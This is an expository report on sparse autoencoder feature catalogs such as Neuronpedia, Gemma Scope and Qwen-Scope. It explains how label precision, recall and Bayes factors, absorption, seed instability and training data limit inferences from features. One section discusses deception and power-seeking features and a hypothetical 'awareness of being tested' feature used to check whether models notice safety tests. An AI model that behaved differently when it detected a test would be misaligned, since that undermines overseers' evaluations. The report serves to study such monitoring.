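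Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features* says that GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 wrote many of the site's labels from the highest-scoring passages. Users can vote on these labels or write their own. Labels on newer pages often come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, through a method whose name suggests that it also considers the output words.

Some labels are doubtful. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma 2 2B feature as terms related to "density", but the output words that the feature promotes most include "DEN", "Den", "Denison" and "denial", so it may be about the letters "den" instead. The output words aren't enough to tell, because a feature can be active on one kind of text and promote another.

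One Gemma 3 4B feature is labeled "CB, callback, SAM, Charlie", a list of words with no obvious common meaning. A Gemma 3 27B feature is labeled ["Alpine.js, Filament, OpenAPI version"], and Neuronpedia displays its density as 0.000 percent. Allowing for rounding, that feature was active on fewer than about 610 of 122 million tokens. The model that writes the labels produces one whether or not the passages have much in common, so a label is no evidence that the feature represents a single concept, and researchers have to test that separately.

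### The main public catalogs

Neuronpedia, created by Johnny Lin, hosts catalogs from many research groups. In 2026, it held over five terabytes of data, and users could search more than 50 million features and other directions. It also has pages for 8.6 million neurons in ten models, according to its *Introduction*.

Most of the models on the site have publicly available weights, because an outside group cannot record a model's internal activity without them. For closed models, outside groups depend on what the developer releases. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, and OpenAI published a viewer for it.

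The table lists some of the larger collections for open models. The token counts are for typical Neuronpedia pages, and other pages from the same collection may use different text.

| Collection | Models | Features per autoencoder | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | Sizes include 16,000 and 131,000 | Pages: 4.7 million tokens of the Pile, a mixed collection of text |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 33,000 or 131,000 | Pages: 3.1 million tokens of SlimPajama, which is mostly web text |
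| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | Pages for chat models: 122 million tokens of conversations |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 33,000 to 131,000 | Training: the developer's own pretraining text |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Three Qwen3 models | 16,000 or 65,000 for the smallest model | Training: FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages |

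Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to *Gemma Scope* (2024), in December 2025. It includes autoencoders for three places in every layer, transcoders, and some tools that combine several layers. McDougall and colleagues trained the main autoencoders on text similar to Gemma 3's training data. For the chat versions, they continued training on real users' prompts with answers generated by Gemma.

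*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a collection of autoencoders from Alibaba's Qwen team. The collection covers every layer of seven models, usually with two autoencoders per layer. Adding up the sizes of the autoencoders across all layers gives about 37 million features. Outsiders can't check which subjects the training text covered, because it came from the company's internal data.

A collection contains many more features than distinct concepts. Two autoencoders for the same layer describe the same activity, and neighboring layers may contain similar features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, who built the Qwen3-Instruct collection, also discuss feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for legal text might become separate features for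 contracts, court rulings and statutes.

Feature absorption is a related problem in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's activations. The feature for legal text might then be inactive on contracts, despite its label. The entries in a catalog therefore depend on both the model and the size of the autoencoder. Similarly, the number of regions in a brain atlas depends on how finely its makers divide the cortex.

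Researchers have not settled which autoencoder is best, and McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an autoencoder or its features. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, their team at Google DeepMind says it has given basic research on such tools a lower priority, though it is releasing a larger collection of them.

### A feature page compared with a Neurosynth location page

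Neurosynth's location pages have a similar purpose to Neuronpedia's feature pages. A user can look up which studies and terms are associated with activation at a chosen point in the brain.

| Information | Neurosynth location page | Neuronpedia feature page |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry describes | A point with x, y and z coordinates and an adjustable radius | A numbered feature in one autoencoder, at one place in a model |
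| Examples | Studies that report activation nearby, with their titles, authors and journals | Passages with the feature's value on each token |
| Meaning | A list of terms, each with a z-score and posterior probability | Usually one written label, sometimes with a score out of 100 |
| Base rate | Not listed, though the database can supply it | Activation density |
| Related entries | Regions that are active in the same studies or connected at rest | Features with similar directions and, on some pages, correlated neurons |
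| Effects | None | Output words that the feature promotes or suppresses |
| New tests | None on the page | The user can enter text and see the feature's values |

Neurosynth and Neuronpedia use different kinds of evidence to identify related entries. Neurosynth searches its database for studies that report activation within 6 mm of the chosen point, then finds other regions active in those studies. Its connectivity map comes from scans of 1,000 people at rest, so it doesn't depend on which tasks researchers chose. Neuronpedia lists features with similar directions, but these features aren't necessarily active on the same text.

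The most important difference for reverse inference is that Neurosynth gives every term a posterior probability, while a feature page doesn't give the probability that its label is correct when the feature is active. A Neurosynth user can convert the posterior to a Bayes factor and combine that with a more realistic prior. Feature pages also don't usually show how well other labels would fit.

Suppose a feature has the label "legal text" and a density of 0.1 percent. In a scan of 10 million tokens, it was active on 10,000. To fill in a two-by-two table like Neurosynth's, someone would have to find out how many of those 10,000 tokens were in legal text and how much of the remaining text was also legal. If 8,000 of the active tokens were in legal text and the corpus contained 500,000 legal tokens, the result would be:

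| | Legal text | Other text | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Feature not active | 492,000 | 9,498,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 9,500,000 | 10,000,000 |

P(activation | legal) is 0.016 and P(activation | not legal) is about 0.00021, which gives a Bayes factor of 76. An activation would be strong evidence of legal text, although the feature was inactive on more than 98 percent of legal tokens. The feature page gives only the totals in the last column.

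A reader can't fill in the rest of the table from the displayed passages. These have the highest values, so they are a poor sample of the 10,000 activations, and they exclude legal text on which the feature was inactive. *Announcing Neuronpedia* warns that such examples can mislead, and gives this as the reason for letting users test features on their own text. A user could enter a contract and find that the feature stays at zero, but would need many legal texts, chosen without looking at the feature first, to estimate how often that happens.

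## Measuring how selective a language-model feature is

A feature page shows how often a feature is active but not how often its label is right. Researchers measure this with two proportions:

precision = P(concept | feature active)

recall = P(feature active | concept)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its label. This is the posterior probability of the concept given that the feature is active, with the concept's frequency in the corpus as the prior. Recall is how often the feature is active on text that fits the label, which is the forward inference. The hypothetical feature for legal text had a precision of 0.80 (8,000 of its 10,000 active tokens) and a recall of 0.016.

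The Bayes factor is recall divided by P(feature active | no concept). Researchers rarely have that second probability, but they can also get the Bayes factor from precision and the concept's frequency:

Bayes factor = [precision / (1 − precision)] / [frequency / (1 − frequency)]

For the legal feature, this gives a Bayes factor of 4 / 0.053, or 76, the same value as the full two-by-two table gives. Precision alone is not enough to show selectivity, because if 80 percent of the corpus were legal text, a feature that was active at random would also have a precision of 0.80, but its Bayes factor would be 1.

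### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues made one of the clearest measurements of this kind in their small one-layer model. One of its features is active on text in Arabic script, which includes Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. This script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The Bayes factor follows from those two figures:

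posterior odds = 0.81 / 0.19 = 4.26

prior odds = 0.0013 / 0.9987 = 0.0013

Bayes factor = 4.26 / 0.0013 ≈ 3,300

Poldrack's Bayes factor for language in Broca's area was 2.3. The Arabic feature's precision is almost the same as the legal feature's, but its Bayes factor is 43 times as large because Arabic script is much rarer in the corpus than the hypothetical legal text.

The evidence also depends on how active the feature is.

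| Activity of the feature | Share of tokens in Arabic script | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25 percent | 260 |
| Any activity | 81 percent | 3,300 |
| Above 5 | 98 percent | 38,000 |

The last Bayes factor is very approximate. If the 98 percent is rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 30,000 to 50,000.

The feature misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another feature was active instead. When the model splits a character into several tokens, the feature is usually active only on the last one. Its recall would therefore be higher for whole passages than for single tokens.

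Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the presence of Arabic script across 40 million tokens. For rare events, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is roughly the square root of precision times recall. If the feature were either on or off, with a precision of 0.81, its recall would be about 0.74² / 0.81, or 0.68. This estimate is rough because the feature's activity also varies in strength.

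A feature for a script is easy to test because each character belongs to a known block of Unicode, the standard for encoding text, so a program can check millions of tokens. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge picking features that were easy to analyze, but even their feature for DNA sequences was harder to test. Their program looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G, but it missed sequences containing spaces, punctuation or gaps. The feature was often right where the program was wrong, so using the program to measure the feature's precision would underestimate it.

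Deception is much harder to check. The same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the speaker believes. To measure a deception feature's recall, people would have to find deceptive text without using the feature, and they would often disagree about what counts. Even if everyone agreed that the feature's precision was 0.81, its Bayes factor would be uncertain because it also depends on how common deception is in the corpus. The Bayes factor would be about 4,300 if deception occurred in 0.1 percent of the corpus, but 81 if it occurred in 5 percent.

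### Why the top passages look so convincing

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model that Anthropic offered to the public. No simple program could check most of these features, so they used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a feature's label fitted the text that activated the feature. A score of 0 meant the label was irrelevant, 1 that it was vaguely related, 2 that it was loosely related to the active text or fitted the text nearby, and 3 that it clearly described the active text.

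They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure. The strongest activations fitted the labels very well, but weaker ones fitted progressively less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions, and the transit feature was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

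*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers several explanations for weak values. The model might be less confident that the concept is present, in which case a reader could treat the value as graded evidence. The autoencoder might be mixing several concepts. Or the label might be too narrow, and "famous landmarks" might describe the bridge feature better. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the bridge feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge.

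This can happen even if every passage on the feature's page is about the bridge. Suppose a feature has 10,000 activations, most of them weak.

| Strength | Activations | Fit the label | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 98 | 98 percent |
| Medium | 2,900 | 2,030 | 70 percent |
| Weak | 7,000 | 1,400 | 20 percent |
| All | 10,000 | 3,528 | 35 percent |

The label is wrong for almost two thirds of all activations, but a page of 20 strong passages would probably contain no errors. The top passages are also an unfair test because whoever wrote the label usually saw them first and chose words to fit them.

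Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations because strong ones have the most impact on the model's behavior. That is reasonable when studying how the feature affects the model's output, but less reassuring for someone who treats any activation as a sign of the concept. That person could count only the strong activations, which would raise precision to 98 percent. However, only 98 of the 3,528 correct activations would remain, so recall would fall by a factor of 36.

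The four features had simple meanings and were not a representative sample. Templeton and colleagues also applied the ratings to randomly chosen features and neurons, and the features' activations fitted their labels significantly better than the neurons' did. This supports using features rather than neurons, but does not give the probability that a typical label is correct.

Researchers can test a feature's label on text that a rival label would cover. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. It could have represented Python or spelling mistakes, but it was also active on similar errors in other programming languages and inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was active on division by zero too. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, although they suspected that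 other features also represent errors.

### Scoring a label automatically

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's best labels for GPT-2 neurons. Each label had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting its neuron's activity. Only 0.6 percent of the GPT-2 neurons had labels that scored this high.

For each neuron's label, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. They also collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted the label. On average, a neuron was active on 64 percent of the text that fitted its label (recall, as this report uses the term), and 50 percent of the text that activated it fitted the label (precision). Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round because they ask how well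 the label predicts the neuron. The precision depends on their mix of specially written and collected sentences, so it may be different for ordinary text.

A neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The original scores could miss such errors because they used only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is a 0.5 percent chance that at least one of the five random passages will mention it. The label could get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of what it describes.

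These results are about neurons, and sparse autoencoders may do better, but the weakness in the scoring method applies to both. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined 18 ways to score a label and illustrated the problem with a unit that is active only on pets. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table converts their results to the terms used here. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

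| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect precision only because every picture shows an animal. Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the unit cannot tell that "pet" is the better label. Recall has the opposite weakness, because it is the same for "pet" as for the narrower "dog" and "cat".

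Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the scoring methods on real units. They made correct labels too broad by applying them to extra items at random, or too narrow by removing half the items they covered. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Precision alone never fell when the label became too broad, and recall alone fell for only 46 percent of units when the label became too narrow.

The correlation between a label and a unit's activity passed both tests when the researchers used all the data. When they used a mixture of top and random passages, as OpenAI's method does, it detected labels that were too broad only 60 percent of the time. Overlap also passed, as did the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

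F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Many of the methods failed because the concepts were rare. Features are rarely active, so simple accuracy tends to make their labels look good. Suppose a feature is active on one of 1,000 passages, and its label fits that passage and one other. The label is correct for 99.9 percent of the passages, although the feature is active on only half of those the label fits, a recall of 0.5.

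Paulo and colleagues designed tests that need less compute and include weak activations and inactive passages. In detection, a language model uses a feature's label to predict whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it uses the label to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A label that describes the right words but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

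The evaluation used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each of more than 500 features, with ten active passages from each tenth of the activation range. Labels based only on the most strongly activating passages were better at ruling out inactive text but missed more of the active passages, especially the weaker ones. This is direct evidence that such labels are less accurate at ordinary activation levels than they appear.

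Fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than the other automatic scores did. Across 81 labels, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for OpenAI's simulation method and 0.59 for detection. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B cost about $590 for detection and about $680 for fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

A detection score does not give a probability for ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the feature. Suppose the label fits 80 of the 100 active passages and 10 of the 100 inactive ones. Detection is then correct for 85 percent of the test passages, and 80 of the 90 passages that fit the label (89 percent) activate the feature.

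In ordinary text, the feature might be active in only 1 percent of passages. Out of 10,000 passages, it would be active in 100, and 80 of those would fit the label. But 990 of the 9,900 passages where it is inactive would also fit the label, so recall would be 80 / 1,070, or about 7 percent. The balanced test works like Neurosynth's prior of 0.5.

Random inactive passages can also be too easy to tell apart from active ones. A label such as "contract law" needs testing against other legal documents, but a random sample may contain mostly recipes and sports reports. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of inactive passages needs more work.

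### Features that miss their own concept

Recall matters most when someone takes an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent. The Bayes factor for inactivity is:

(1 − recall) / (1 − P(feature active | no concept))

For most features the denominator is close to 1, so inactivity multiplies the odds of the concept by about 0.1 if recall is 0.9, but by about 0.8 if recall is 0.2. For the imaginary legal feature, which has a recall of 0.016, inactivity on a single token is almost no evidence against legal text.

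One cause of low recall is feature absorption, which results from the autoencoder's penalty on active features. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If each active feature adds a penalty of 0.1, as in the earlier example of French and legal text, the total penalty is 0.2. If the direction of the "short" feature also includes the first-letter information, that feature can reconstruct the token by itself, and the penalty falls to 0.1. Training therefore favors a first-letter feature that is inactive on "short", even though "short" starts with S.

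In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. First letters are a convenient test because, as with Arabic script, a program can check every answer. Features that seemed to represent a first letter varied widely in precision and recall. None of the autoencoders matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. The model therefore held information about first letters that no single feature fully captured. Adjusting the autoencoder's settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

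Researchers now use this test to compare new kinds of autoencoder. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) first finds the direction in the model's activity that best indicates a given letter, then measures how far a token's activity extends in that direction. It counts full absorption when the letter's main features are all inactive and a single other feature accounts for at least 40 percent of that distance. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts, which are closer to the labels people care about.

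A concept can also be spread across several features. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a first-letter feature as split if a classifier's F1 score rises by more than 0.03 when it is given one more feature. Together, such features may have good recall even though each one is inactive on much of the relevant text, as with the Arabic feature and its companion for the prefix "al-".

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that does not need a label. They collected 15 short texts on which a feature was active, including the ten on which it was most active. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it is active.

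They tested 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Most scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels had an automatic score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. So a feature with a good label can still have poor sensitivity. The individual scores are imprecise because each is based on only ten texts. A feature that scores 0.5 could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

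Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations. They asked people to compare the new texts with the originals without telling them which were which. People rated 79 percent of the 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of the real examples in the test, so poor imitation explains few of the failures.

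The overall results are probably too favorable. To be included, a feature had to be active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and to stay active on at least 90 percent of its examples after the researchers shortened them. These rules excluded 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders, including rare features and those that depend on a long context.

Sensitivity can also be much higher than recall for the label. If all of a "legal text" feature's examples are court rulings, GPT-4.1-mini will write more court rulings, and the feature could score 1.0 even if it is inactive on every contract.

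Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity. Average scores were 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that labels scored better in larger autoencoders. A plausible reason for both results is that larger autoencoders have narrower features, which are easier to describe but more likely to activate in place of one another. Choosing an autoencoder by its label scores alone might therefore lead to features that miss more examples of their concepts.

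### From a topic to a mental process

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, power-seeking and other potentially dangerous behavior. They cautioned against reading too much into these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Their rating method could not distinguish between these three, because a feature active on a novel about a con man would get the top score for "deception" even if the model was summarizing the novel honestly.

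The same problem would arise if a developer used a feature to find out whether a model knows it is being tested. For example, a developer might report in a system card, the document it publishes about a new model, that a feature labeled "awareness of being tested" is active in 60 percent of safety tests and 5 percent of ordinary conversations.

These figures give a Bayes factor of 12, but only for the claim that a conversation is a test, which the developer already knows. Let W stand for "the model is aware of the test" and A for "the feature is active". Within the safety tests, the probability the developer wants is:

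P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

The system card reports only P(A), which is 0.60. The table shows two situations that would both produce it.

| | Feature responds to awareness | Feature responds to artificial-looking text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the model is aware, P(W) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Feature active when the model is aware, P(A given W) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Feature active when it is not aware, P(A given not W) | 0.075 | 0.60 |
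| Feature active in all tests, P(A) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of awareness when the feature is active | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability of awareness when the feature is inactive | 0.075 | 0.10 |

In the second situation, the tests contain invented companies and unlikely emergencies, and the feature is active on such text whether or not the model is aware of the test. This is a realistic worry, since inserting a few words activated many of the supposed reasoning features in the 2026 study. Absorption creates the opposite risk. The feature might be inactive on programming tests because a narrower feature for coding benchmarks is active instead, so its inactivity would not show that the model was unaware.

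To tell the situations apart, the developer would need P(A | W) and P(A | not W). Estimating these requires tests where someone already knows whether the model was aware. The developer could sort the tests by whether the model wrote that it was being tested. But this would count the model as unaware whenever it was aware and didn't say so, and reading the feature would be most useful in those cases.

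## Sampling biases in feature catalogs compared with neuroimaging

A feature's precision and recall can differ from one body of text to another. The text used to train the autoencoder determines which features exist, and the text that the catalog's builders later scan determines each feature's base rate, example passages and label.

### One neuron on four sets of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the scanned text on BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 English sentences from four sources through the model and, for each source, read the ten sentences on which a neuron had its highest values. Neurons are part of the model, so the units were the same for every source.

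Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning on each of three sources:

| Source | Examples among the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Events on a particular date, such as an air battle in 1940 |
| Online novels | Characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase |

Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions might have labeled it a neuron for song meanings. The 25 neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources.

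This is partly because each source covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from BERT's activity. Similar sentences also produce similar activity in BERT, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common.

Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. They agreed that 80 percent of the sets for neurons had a pattern, but so did 82 percent of the sets for random directions in the model's activity. A random direction has no special role in the model, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is weak evidence that a unit represents that pattern.

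A mixed corpus does not necessarily solve the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may escape the illusion, partly because their top passages came from at least two subsets of the Pile, but concedes that a neuron might still reach its highest values in only one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this is common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest values on one source with its ten highest on another, the two ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, all ten sentences from one source would outrank all ten from the other, so a combined top-ten list would draw on only one source.

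The study tested neurons rather than features, and it used single sentences and BERT's last layer. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find units with more consistent meanings, so the effect may be smaller for features. But a catalog that scans one corpus and displays the top passages cannot show how large the effect is.

### Which features an autoencoder learns

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, to test the effect of the training text. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, but one used the Pile and the other used conversations with chatbots. The table shows how much of the variance in the model's activity each autoencoder reconstructed.

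| Training text | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81 percent | 74 percent |
| The Pile | 75 percent | 81 percent |

The two autoencoders differed much more on one specific concept, refusal, than the gap of about six points would suggest. The team calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference in the model's activity between harmful and harmless instructions. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the conversation autoencoder did.

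The conversation autoencoder's most relevant features were active at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. The most similar feature in the Pile autoencoder seemed to represent harm more generally and was often active on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for them, whereas text about harm is common.

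The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. These results come from one small model, with a single autoencoder for each combination of text and model, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of them.

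Rare concepts are less likely to get a feature because an autoencoder has a fixed number of features, and training favors those that reduce total reconstruction error most. If two features reduce error equally each time their concepts appear, the one whose concept appears once in 10,000 tokens reduces total error 1,000 times as much as the one whose concept appears once in 10 million.

Even very large dictionaries leave out concepts that the model can use. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them. The model may still represent a borough that is missing from the catalog.

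One remedy is to train autoencoders on text about the subject of interest. O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. The autoencoders explained up to 20 percent more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders and learned features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. They probably describe other text less well, as Kissane and colleagues found when they tested their conversation autoencoder on the Pile.

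### Changing only the random seed

Two autoencoders can also learn different features from identical text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. Only 42 percent of the 32,768 features were shared. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30 percent were shared.

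In a comparison of nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each one had no match in the other eight. Unmatched features had lower label scores on average, but some scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on a detection test. The feature it was paired with in another autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A good label score therefore does not show that another training run would find the same feature.

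In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. This is higher than the earlier 42 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and they used smaller autoencoders, which Paulo and Belrose had found agree more.

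Most features in the GPT-2 study reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Their labels more often described fragments of words, and removing these features had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the model's activity in every run, but each run divided that part into different features.

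The features that change between runs seem to matter less in the model, which limits the practical damage. But rare features recur least often across runs, so someone who looks up a rare concept is more likely to encounter an unstable feature.

The amount of training text also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less text with one trained on 500 million tokens of FineWeb, a web corpus. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of the features closely matched those from the 500-million-token run after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Even the smallest run was close to the largest on other measures, such as reconstruction. An autoencoder can therefore pass the usual quality tests even though few of its features would match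 those learned from more text.

They also compared random samples of the model's activity with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples generally gave worse reconstruction, but they gave better label scores in 79 percent of comparisons. Selecting unusual examples can thus make features look easier to interpret while the autoencoder describes ordinary activity less accurately.

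Users of Gemma Scope can't check whether its features depend on the random seed by comparing its autoencoders with one another. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders started from the same seed, so features in different layers may resemble each other partly for that reason.

### Text missing from the scan

Many of the public corpora are mostly English web text, so they contain few examples in other languages. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens for Bricken and colleagues' small model. At the same share, the 4.7 million tokens behind a typical Gemma Scope page would include about 6,100 Arabic tokens, or about 24 passages of 256 tokens. If one in 100 of those tokens came from legal documents, a feature for Arabic legal text could be active on about 60 tokens.

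A catalog built from short passages misses features that depend on distant context. A feature that needs 500 tokens of earlier text can never be active in a 256-token passage, and in a 1,024-token passage it can be active on at most about half of the tokens. Its measured density therefore depends on passage length.

The choice of stored passages can also make a label look better than it is. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad. It proposes testing them on sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Public pages usually don't store such sentences.

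### The biases compared

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI systems has problems similar to those neuroimaging has had, including reverse inference. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, some of the fish's voxels seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Hu and colleagues compare the history of neuroimaging with that of AI interpretability and argue that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it.

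Both papers are mainly about methods of inference rather than databases. The comparison in the table is an inference from evidence about each field, and no one has tested it as a whole.

| Source of bias | Neuroimaging databases | Feature catalogs | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of subjects | Topics that laboratories chose to study | Text that builders chose to scan | Yes |
| Thresholds and extremes | Peaks that passed a study's statistical threshold | Values above the encoder's threshold, and pages that favor the highest | Yes |
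| Vocabulary | BrainMap's codes or the words in papers | Words and concepts familiar to the labeling model | Yes |
| Labeler's expectations | Authors may interpret an activation to fit earlier findings | A model writes a label from the passages it sees | Yes |
| Related observations | Several contrasts from one paper | Many tokens from one document | Yes |
| Gaps in coverage | Scans that cut off the lower cerebellum | Passages too short for some features | Yes |
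| Missing nulls | Contrasts without peaks rarely enter the database | The scan can record every zero | No |
| New data | Requires new experiments | Requires running the model on new text | No |
| Identity of the unit | A location exists whatever the database contains | A feature depends on the training text and seed | No |

In both neuroimaging databases and feature catalogs, the mix of topics determines the prior. The share of fear studies in Neurosynth, or of legal text in a catalog's corpus, is a good prior for a new case only if that case resembles those in the collection.

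Thresholds can exaggerate selectivity in both feature catalogs and neuroimaging. Suppose a feature's values before thresholding are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 2 on legal text and 1 on other formal text. With a threshold of 2, the feature is active on 50 percent of legal tokens and 16 percent of the others, a ratio of 3.2. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces these to 2.3 and 0.13 percent but increases the ratio to 17. Small samples also exaggerated selectivity in the earlier example of pain and fear.

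A feature's threshold is part of its definition, so the ratio of 17 is correct for anyone who uses that feature with that threshold. It would be wrong only as a description of the model's underlying activity. In neuroimaging, by contrast, the effective threshold depends on the number of volunteers and the statistical test, so one database mixes many different thresholds.

Vocabulary limits labels differently in BrainMap and in feature catalogs. When no existing category fits, BrainMap's coders have to use the closest one until the team creates another. A language model can write any label, but it may still give a familiar one to a feature that matches no human concept. Free wording also makes labels harder to compare, since "contracts", "legal text" and "formal agreements" could describe the same feature.

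Expectations probably affect feature labels more than neuroimaging labels. *Appendix G* of Andy's Brain Book, a neuroimaging tutorial, notes that Neurosynth lists more than 1,500 studies for the amygdala, with tasks ranging from fear to judging whether a face looks trustworthy. It warns that researchers who explain such an activation afterwards will tend to favor the story they find most persuasive. Most researchers still choose their task before they see the scan, whereas the labels in a feature catalog are nearly always post hoc explanations of the activations.

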